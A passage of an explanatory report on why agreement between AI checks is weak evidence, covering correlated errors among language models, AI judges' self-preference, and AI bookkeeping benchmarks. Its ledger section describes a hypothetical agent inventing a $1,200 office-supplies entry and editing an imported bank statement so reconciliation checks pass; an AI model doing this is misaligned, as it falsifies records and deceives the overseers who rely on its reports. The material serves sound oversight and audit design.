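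The theorem is about the average over many pairs of versions. A particular pair may do better than independence, for instance if the two versions happen to fail on entirely different inputs. Improving each version separately can remove this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, which builds on the model, examines how debugging can make individual versions more reliable but may also make them less diverse. That is plausible if all the teams debug against the same test cases, because the remaining faults are then the ones those tests can't detect.

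### The effective number of checks

A single figure can summarise how much overlap costs a group of checks. Suppose that *n* checks estimate the same quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The average of their answers then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent checks would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checks:

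*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Researchers usually credit it to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965).

| Correlation of errors | 2 checks | 5 checks | 10 checks | Any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
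| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand checks are worth no more than two independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026), which proposes a way to combine scores from several language models acting as judges, uses this limit to argue for panels of only three. The correlations in the table are not extreme. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two.

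*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes an average of standardised errors, and gives the variance of the raw average only if all the checks have equal error variances. The formula also treats every check alike. If five of ten checks are copies of one another and the other five are independent, the average correlation is 0.22 and the effective number is 3.3, but someone who spots the copies can discard four and keep six independent checks.

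Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias. If ten bathroom scales all read two kilograms too high, plus independent random errors, the formula gives ten independent scales, but their average is still about two kilograms too high.

A majority vote also behaves differently from an average. In the example of easy and hard entries, the correlation between two systems' misses is 0.49, so by the formula seven systems are worth 1.8 independent ones. Yet a majority vote of those seven did worse than one system alone. Eckhardt and Lee had similar grounds for doubting that a single correlation could describe joint failure, since the chance of failing together changes from one input to the next. The effective number is a useful reminder not to simply count the checks, but it can't replace P(pass | true) and P(pass | false) for the whole set of checks in Bayes' rule.

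### Lewis's witnesses

Agreement can still be impressive when every source is poor. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the classic case for this in 1946, with the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. His argument runs as follows:

1. Several witnesses give the same account of an event.
2. If a witness is not telling the truth, there are a great many false accounts that the witness could give.
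3. The witnesses speak independently, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they all picked the same false account.
4. If they are telling the truth, agreement is exactly what one would expect.
5. Agreement is therefore far more likely if the account is true, and enough of it can make even an improbable account highly probable.

Lewis compared the coincidence to drawing the one white marble from a very large lot again and again.

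The argument is strong when its premises hold. In a case with 100 equally likely suspects, suppose each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. The probability that Smith is guilty is then 30% if one witness names Smith, and 95% if two independent witnesses do.

Much of that strength comes from how many different false accounts the sources could have given. A check on a ledger entry has only two possible answers, so two checks that err on the same false entry will agree, because both pass it. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of coherence that captures this difference. It divides the probability that the reported claims are all true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two sources that say the same thing, the result is one divided by the prior probability of what they say. That is 100 for the two witnesses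 against Smith, but only 1.3 for two passes on a ledger entry that already had a 75% chance of being true. Agreement would be more striking if two systems separately worked out each person's employer, start date and first wage.

The assumption that mistaken witnesses pick suspects at random can also be false. If Smith is the only suspect with a limp, and the street was dark enough for any limping man to look like him, two honest witnesses who never met may well both wrongly identify Smith.

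Lewis thought that agreement supports a story only if the witnesses are independent. A novelist can make a story coherent, he wrote, and it would be absurd if unreliable reporters served the truth when they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". He also thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that independent witnesses who agree closely enough can make a story credible even if no report has any credibility by itself. The dispute matters in philosophy because coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. As *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains, if agreement among witnesses can produce a high probability of truth, perhaps agreement among beliefs can too.

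Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argued that Lewis was right on this point, generalising an earlier proof by Michael Huemer. If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged, the witness is just as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true, so its ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. The ratios of conditionally independent reports can be multiplied, so two such reports also have a combined ratio of 1. An AI check that passes 60% of true entries and 60% of false ones is therefore worthless, and so are a thousand independent checks of that kind, even when they all pass the same entry. Olsson also allowed that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of their agreement without destroying it. He cited Alvin Goldman's proof that witnesses who merely copy others add nothing.

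The proof holds only for this definition of independence. Huemer later decided that his refutation of BonJour was mistaken, because he no longer thought conditional independence captured what people ordinarily mean by independent witnesses. Olsson replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the standard definition has proved useful across philosophy and computer science. It also lets someone checking a ledger multiply probabilities in Bayes' rule. Without it, they would need another way to calculate how much evidence two passes provide.

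McGrew (2025) argues in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness doesn't lose credibility by reporting something unlikely if it is unlikely only because it is specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery. When an unlikely report does reduce a witness's credibility, agreement with another independent witness can restore some of it.

### When dependent evidence confirms more

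Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found cases where independent evidence does not beat dependent evidence of the same quality. In their model, an instrument is fully reliable with probability *r*, meaning it always gives the right answer. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive result with probability *a* whatever the truth is. Nobody knows which kind they have. Bovens and Hartmann ask whether, after one positive result, it is better to get a second from the same instrument or from a different one.

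Suppose again that a quarter of the entries are false, but that the instrument has only a 0.2 chance of working (*r*) and a broken one returns a positive at random with probability 0.1 (*a*). After one positive result, the chance that the entry is false is 8.7%. A second positive from another instrument of the same type reduces this to 2.6%, while a second positive from the *same* instrument reduces it to 1.3%. A broken instrument is unlikely to return two positives in a row, so the repeated result is good evidence that this instrument works, and if it works, the entry is certainly true.

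Independent instruments are better in this model only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than one half. This always holds when a broken instrument returns a yes at least half the time, which is the more worrying case for an AI agent instructed to resolve differences. With *a* at 0.9 and *r* still at 0.2, the first pass leaves a 20.7% chance that the entry is false. A second pass from the same instrument lowers it only to 20.3%, while one from a different instrument lowers it to 17.0%.

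Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive result can reduce confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose an instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 90% of the time, whether or not the prediction is right. An investigator uses it to test two predictions of a hypothesis that starts at even odds. Each prediction has a 20% chance of being right if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. One positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 55%. A positive result for the other prediction then lowers it to 51%, because an instrument that confirms two such unlikely predictions is probably unreliable.

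These results depend on how instruments go wrong. In the model, a broken instrument gives a new random answer each time, so repeating the test can expose it, but a program that misreads a contract will misread it the same way on every run. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random instruments with systematically biased sources and found that the usual preference for varied evidence returned. Claveau also considered intermediate degrees of independence and found that more independence does not always mean stronger confirmation.

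The biased model usually seems more accurate for AI checks, because rerunning a system on the same records tends to reproduce its misunderstandings. The exception may apply to a system whose answers vary a lot from run to run. Consistent answers from such a system would show that it is not guessing, but it could still be misreading the contract.

Agreement also has a more general limit as evidence. In 2003 Bovens and Hartmann showed that no measure of coherence, or how well a set of reports fits together, can guarantee that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, even if the reports are independent, each has some credibility, and everything else is equal. They constructed two sets of three claims whose ranking by probability changes with the reliability of the sources, so whichever set is rated more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Olsson proved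 a similar theorem in 2005. These results may matter less in practice, because computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, for nearly all the established measures, greater coherence goes with higher probability in most cases.

### What an agreement rate cannot reveal

The reconciling agent in the placement example reported a 98% match. It would be convenient if that number revealed how accurate the ledger and the agent were. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates of two sources that each answer yes or no, and let *j* be the share of cases in which both are wrong. The sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

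agreement rate = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*j*.

Two sources can agree 98% of the time whether each is wrong in 1% of cases or in 25%. The first happens when they never err on the same case, and the second when they err together in 24% of cases.

Assuming independence removes this freedom, because *j* must then equal *e*₁ × *e*₂. With three sources there are three pairs and three unknown error rates, which is enough to find an answer. Suppose that every pair agrees 82% of the time, and that errors are independent and equally common on true and false records. Then either all three sources are wrong 10% of the time or all three are wrong 90% of the time. The agreement rates would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) notes that any such method needs a further assumption to choose between the two.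 It is usually safe to assume that most sources do better than chance.

The independence assumption is more dangerous. If three sources are each wrong 25% of the time, and each pair is wrong together in 16% of cases, each pair also agrees 82% of the time. The calculation would give an error rate of 10% for every source, and the match rates would not reveal the mistake.

Adding more sources does not solve the problem if their errors may be correlated in any way. Ten sources give 45 pairwise agreement rates, but ten error rates and 45 rates of joint error are unknown. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to an earlier method that tried to recover error rates from agreement rates, because the correlation between two sources can vary independently of how often each is wrong. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) makes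 progress by assuming that sources fall into groups and depend on each other only within a group, and it tries to detect the groups from the answers. Even so, it acknowledges that its model is in general not identifiable, meaning that different accuracies can produce the same answers.

Estimating an error rate from a match rate therefore requires information from outside the two sources, such as a good reason to believe that their errors are unrelated, or a random sample of records whose true outcomes people have established directly.

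## Shared errors and favouritism among AI models

When the right answers are known, researchers can count how often two sources are wrong together instead of estimating it from how often they agree. John Knight and Nancy Leveson did this for software in the 1980s, and several groups have recently done it for language models. Nearly all of these studies found far more shared errors than chance would produce.

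### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by writing two versions, running both on huge numbers of inputs, and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed, which avoided having to work out the right output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, noted that two earlier experiments had checked their programs this way, so neither could have found an error that both versions shared.

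Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of one program from a single specification. The program reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each had a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the 28th program's.

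Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the students' universities did not explain the overlap. One such fault was in a test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at a chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

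About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson doubted that the specification caused the shared faults, because an earlier project had exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss the misconceptions that people share. If the second explanation is right, the errors that remain in a well-tested checking system might be the ones it shares with other well-tested systems.

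Some supporters of the method, called N-version programming, did not welcome the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The researchers had tested only one small application, and concluded that several versions together might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that the method was useless.

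Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five agent systems, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

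Using different programming languages did not prevent shared errors. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

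Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Most of that reduction came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times by itself. The worst 5% of the three-program groups each failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the benefit of majority voting is lost when AI-generated programs fail on the same problems. They collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models and counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had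 failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, that share fell below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

### When two models are both wrong

A multiple-choice question also shows which wrong answer a model gave. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this to study more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used published answers from two leaderboards, each with over 12,000 questions. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models, and a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349. For every pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

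On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. If someone checks one model's answer by seeing whether another model gives the same one, these shared wrong answers will pass the check.

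More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company raised this share by only about two percentage points. A better checking model will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may match the errors in the report.

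Because accurate models often agree just by being right, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for accuracy, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, or 1.3% of all questions, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1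 − 0.653), or 0.42. For two models that are each right half the time, chance agreement is 33%, so with the same 80% agreement their CAPA would be 0.70.

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a negative score means they agree less. Unlike an earlier measure called error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. When a model gives probabilities for the options, CAPA uses those rather than only the top choice. Observed agreement is then the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions.

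Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models were more similar to each other on two large sets of questions. In one set, this held in all 14 subjects, so no single field was responsible.

### Forecasts and rubric scores

The answers to forecasting questions come from real events, not from an answer key that someone could have got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, taken from the public forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers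 the models had probably seen in training.

The formula for the effective number of checks gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), so these three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. This is a fair estimate of the small benefit of averaging their forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that the models share mistakes, because part of the correlation comes from chance in the outcomes. If two excellent forecasters predicted coin tosses, and their forecasts varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, because each toss would surprise both of them in the same direction.

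Some of the shared error seems to have been avoidable. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, and their average squared error was about twice that of the Metaculus community. Spiro also cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, and a fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions.

A different kind of AI system might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* by comparing systems that score essays, chatbot replies and other texts against a rubric, a list of criteria. Three were ordinary language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted score and write no reasoning. The researchers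 took the 12 wrong scores that each decision model was most confident about in each of seven collections of graded texts, then looked at the scores the three language models had given in the same cases.

The language models repeated Jev's wrong scores 96.0% of the time and the Decider's 86.5% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. The researchers calculated that baseline from how often each language model gave the same wrong score to other texts with the same criterion and human label, which accounts for any habit of marking everything harshly. The exception was a collection of learners' essays, where the language models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than the baseline predicts.

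| Study | What the researchers counted | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, student programmers | Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | about 126 |
| Ron and colleagues, AI coding agents | Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 429 | 115 |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Same wrong answer when both models erred | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both models erred | 42% | 12.7% |
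| Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev | Language-model scores repeating a confident error | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Decider | Language-model scores repeating a confident error | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The two large 2025 studies used models that are now old, including Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini, and Spiro's three models are about the same age. The coding and rubric studies used models released in 2026 and still found shared errors. However, neither repeated the earlier measurements, so they cannot show whether similarity has kept rising with capability. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a more expensive model from each of the three companies, though not the flagship models. These more expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

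### Where the shared errors come from

The clearest evidence of shared errors comes from models with the same developer or base model. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, coming from the same company raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by about seven percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight. Two Llama models, one of which extends a language-only Llama model to handle images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both missed.

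Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A board that bought one to check the other would have missed almost all of the errors on those questions.

Shared training text is a plausible cause of the overlap between unrelated models, but this is hard to test because most developers don't say exactly what they used. Spiro found that, for questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the pattern of the Metaculus community's errors across subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' pattern. This is indirect evidence that the models may have learned the errors from people. But the correlation is based on only five subject areas, and for questions that closed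 after the release it was −0.28.

Models are also trained on each other's output. The published training code for the Decider uses a model related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label artificial examples, and Luna was one of the language models that repeated the Decider's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell how many such examples there were, and they offer this only as one possible explanation for the shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply among models with extra training to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar collections of instructions for that training.

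Architecture, the internal design of the network, may matter less than training. Goel and colleagues compared two models from the Falcon family, one a transformer like most language models and the other built on a different design called Mamba. They concluded that a new architecture may not be enough to make errors differ, but their figures are less clear. Among the instruction-trained versions, the transformer had a CAPA of 0.17 with a comparable Llama model, and the Mamba version had only 0.07. This looks like a real difference, though it is hard to tell what caused it from a single family of models.

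### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Differences in question difficulty, rather than similarities between the models, could in principle explain all of these results. Eckhardt and Lee showed that unrelated programs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. The baselines for the two software experiments treat all inputs as equally hard, so the excess in the table includes this effect. Nogueira and colleagues analysed tests of unusual cases separately to reduce the effect.

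Difficulty of this simple kind can't explain Kim and colleagues' result, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong. A hard question makes both models more likely to be wrong, but there is no obvious reason why it should make them choose the *same* wrong option. A plausible wrong option would explain the agreement. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth, so that better models choose them more often. Suppose that on every question one of the three wrong options receives three quarters of the wrong answers, and the other two receive an eighth each. Two unconnected models would then agree on 59% of their joint errors, almost exactly the figure for Helm.

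Tempting wrong options probably explain much of the average agreement between models, but they are a less convincing explanation for why some pairs agree more than others. All the models on a leaderboard are given the same options, yet models with a common developer or architecture agree more than others of similar accuracy.

Errors in the answer key are a bigger threat to the claim that better models share more errors. If the key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions, two unconnected models that each know half the answers will give the same answer on 35% of the questions both appear to miss, close to the chance level of a third. Two unconnected models that each know 95% of the answers will agree on 91% of such questions, because on most of them both models are right and the key is wrong. Errors in the key alone could therefore make better models appear to share more errors.

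Goel and colleagues have some evidence that wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the whole trend. They sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly, which would put most questions with wrong keys among the hardest, and found only slightly higher similarity there. But they averaged over models of all abilities, which could have diluted an effect confined to the best models.

The rubric study is more exposed to this problem because its right answers are human opinions. In the collections with several raters per text, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Nearly half of the average ratings for the learners' essays were exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider seemed to mark the essays almost half a level too low when the researchers rounded these ratings up, and just right when they rounded down. The AI judges may also have lacked conventions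 that the human raters knew. If so, the judges were all following the same incomplete instructions, like the reconciling agent that misread the placement contract.

The software experiments provide the strongest evidence on this point because a program that uses the wrong circle is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. However, Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguous passage about angles, where the reference program followed one of two reasonable readings.

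The cause of the shared errors affects what a board can do about false placements, but not how many get through a check today. A checking model from another developer might help if the errors come from a shared base model. It will help much less if the cases themselves are misleading, because any system that reads the same case notes will tend to reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Self-preference

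*Self-preference* is the tendency of a model acting as judge to score its own or similar outputs too highly. The simplest way to measure it is to have a model score its own answers and another model's, then compare the averages. However, the judge's own answers may score higher because they are better. If a judge passes 80% of its own answers and 70% of another model's, and the true accuracies are 75% and 65%, it has overrated both by five points. If both models are actually 70% accurate, the whole ten-point gap is self-preference. Separating self-preference from a real difference in quality requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge, such as an answer key or human ratings.

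Kim and colleagues made this comparison on Helm. They used the most accurate model from each provider as a judge, with its answers as the key for marking all the other models. They then subtracted each model's true accuracy from the accuracy the judge gave it. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated stronger ones. Underrating stronger models is inevitable under this method, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake.

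A judge can show this kind of favouritism without recognising its own writing. If one of the two models in the CAPA example, each 80% accurate, marks answers by comparing them with its own, it gives itself 100%. It gives the other model 65% if the two are unrelated and 80% if their CAPA is 0.42. The other model is equally accurate in both cases, so the extra 15 points come only from its similarity to the judge.

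Some public leaderboards try to avoid self-preference by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough. They gave 39 models more than 8,000 questions, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

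Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects real quality, because weaker models also tend to be less similar to a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the nine judges' correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama 51%.

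Goel and colleagues say that this is a correlation. Proving that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that yet. The experiment also can't fully distinguish whether a judge passes a wrong answer because it would have given the same one or because it favours the answer's style. The first explanation seems more likely for questions with a definite answer, but style could matter more when the judge reads something like a case note.

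To separate shared errors from favouritism in the placement example, an evaluator could take people whose employment someone has confirmed or ruled out by phone. Two AI systems would each write a case note for every person, using the same file and claiming a placement. A third AI, from the same family as the first writer, would then accept or reject each note. If it accepted 30% of the false claims from the related system and 20% of those from the other, the facts of the cases could not explain the difference, because both writers had the same ones. If it also accepted 95% of the true claims from each, acceptance would multiply the odds that a claim is true by 4.75 for the unrelated system but only by about 3.2 for the related one. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate each pairing of model and judge separately, because an error rate measured on one writer's notes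 may be wrong for another's.

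## Reconciliations and tests written by the system they check

Often one AI system produces both a record and the check on it. Such a check is less independent than an AI judge's review of case notes that another system wrote. Accountants face the same problem when the clerk who keeps the cash book also reconciles it with the bank.

A normal bank reconciliation is strong evidence because two organisations with opposite interests have recorded the same payments. Money in a shop's account is an asset for the shop and a debt for the bank, so the shop will complain if the statement is too low and the bank will notice if it is too high. A false entry survives only if both record the same wrong amount, which is unlikely without collusion. If one system keeps both sets of books, a single mistake can produce matching false entries, and a system that can edit either set can remove any discrepancy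 between them.

### A difference of 1,200

Suppose that an AI agent keeps the placement programme's accounts and reconciles them with the bank each month. In March the two records look like this:

| Item | Programme's ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Grant received, 3 March | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Rent, 9 March | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Training supplier, 16 March | −$5,400 | −$6,600 |
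| Cheque to an employer, 30 March | −$2,500 | not yet cashed |
| Closing balance | $59,100 | $60,400 |

Part of the gap is due to timing. The employer will cash the $2,500 cheque in April, so the agent subtracts it from the bank's figure and gets $57,900. The ledger shows $59,100, which leaves $1,200 unexplained.

The training supplier caused the difference by taking $6,600 against an invoice for $5,400. A careful bookkeeper would compare the payments one by one, find the overcharge and record that the supplier owes the programme $1,200. But the agent's instructions are to finish the month with no difference, so it adds an entry, dated 31 March, for $1,200 of office supplies that nobody bought. This entry, which accountants call a plug, lowers the ledger's bank balance to $57,900. The two sides then match, and the programme never asks for its money back.

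| Check | Result after the plug |
|---|---|
| Debits equal credits | Passes, because the entry adds $1,200 to expenses and takes $1,200 from cash |
| The balance sheet balances | Passes, for the same reason |
| The ledger's bank balance equals the bank's, adjusted for uncashed cheques | Passes |
| The monthly expense report agrees with the ledger | Passes, because the agent builds the report from the ledger |
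| Spending on office supplies is within budget | Passes if the budget has $1,200 to spare |
| Every payment in the ledger matches one on the bank statement, apart from uncashed cheques | Fails for the office supplies and for the training supplier |
| The supplier's own statement agrees with the ledger | Fails, because the supplier received $6,600 |

April's reconciliation will start from two balances that agree, so the $1,200 won't appear as a difference again unless someone reopens March.

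Matching the payments one by one catches the plug only if the agent can't change the bank's side. Suppose the statement is a file the agent imports and can edit. If the agent changes $6,600 to $5,400, the imported statement closes at $61,600, and subtracting the cheque gives $59,100, the ledger's original figure. The two sides then reconcile without a plug, and every check in the table passes except the last. A reviewer would have to get the statement straight from the bank, for the same reason auditors insist on receiving bank confirmations directly.

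A reviewer who doubts a total will usually ask for the transactions behind it, but a language model can now invent those. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model a company's financial statements and tells it to make up realistic transactions, with descriptions, that add up to each line. The researchers had a harmless purpose, which was to create test data, but the same method could produce transactions to support a false total. Those transactions would reconcile with the total because the model had worked backwards from it.

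Some business software already does several of these jobs. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists finance agents that prepare journal entries, clear open items under matching rules, resolve discrepancies between deliveries and invoices, and review account balances for completeness. The review becomes circular if the agent that clears a difference can write to the records that the reviewing agent reads. Separate permissions can prevent this.

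### How well language models keep books

In 2025 Penrose, a New York accounting software company, tested whether language models could close a business's books, which means recording each month's transactions and settling the balances. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes the test, called AccountingBench. Penrose used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared the models' balances with a human accountant's.

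After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Errors then built up, and the balances were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category. They also recorded some before fully interpreting the source data, and had difficulty correcting them later. Once the books contained errors, the models stopped trying to fix them and made more.

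One month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so a model that checks its work against its own earlier books is relying on its earlier mistakes. The drift was visible because an accountant had kept separate books. A reader with only the models' books would have judged them by an accurate first month, with no outside figure to show when later months went wrong.

Penrose has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models can't do this work unaided. It tested only one company, and the models it used are now out of date. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a newer benchmark, which also comes from interested parties, since Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers and Ramp sells finance software. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, meeting 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on a typical attempt. Meta's Muse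 Spark 1.1 fully solved the most tasks when models had eight attempts at each, but it solved only 21.5% of them at least once. The two benchmarks measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much models have improved.

Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, used invented businesses to separate errors in the entries from errors in the totals, which neither result above does. They gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, and asked each model to write journal entries, cite the documents behind them, and report a balance sheet. The researchers marked the reported balance sheet, then ran the model's entries through an ordinary ledger program and marked the balance sheet it produced.

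DeepSeek Chat reported the right balance sheet in 6.7% of cases, although its entries led to the right one in 47.3%. For three other models, the gap between these two rates was 26 to 31 percentage points. Comparing these models' balance sheets with their own entries would have exposed many errors. The comparison would have worked less well for Grok-4.3, which submitted only 40% of the expected entries. Its balance sheets tended to agree with its entries, but both were incomplete.

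The researchers then showed models the differences between their reported balance sheets and their own entries, and gave them one chance to revise, with no hint of the right answer. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested.

The same feedback did harm when the documents contradicted each other. In those cases the right response was to name the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. After the feedback, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 52 percentage points less often, Qwen 3 235B 17 points less often and Gemini 3 Flash 13 points less often. There were only 23 such cases, so the largest drop was 12 cases and the smallest, which was not statistically significant, was three. Tumpati and colleagues think that a list of differences pushed the models towards making the figures reconcile when they should have questioned the documents. The same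 pressure could lead a bookkeeping agent to record a made-up purchase of office supplies so that the accounts reconcile.

On a smaller set of cases, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and a firmer instruction about citations lowered that by only 1.4 percentage points. This would make a plug harder to spot, because an auditor who traced entries to their documents would find that many legitimate entries also lacked proper support.

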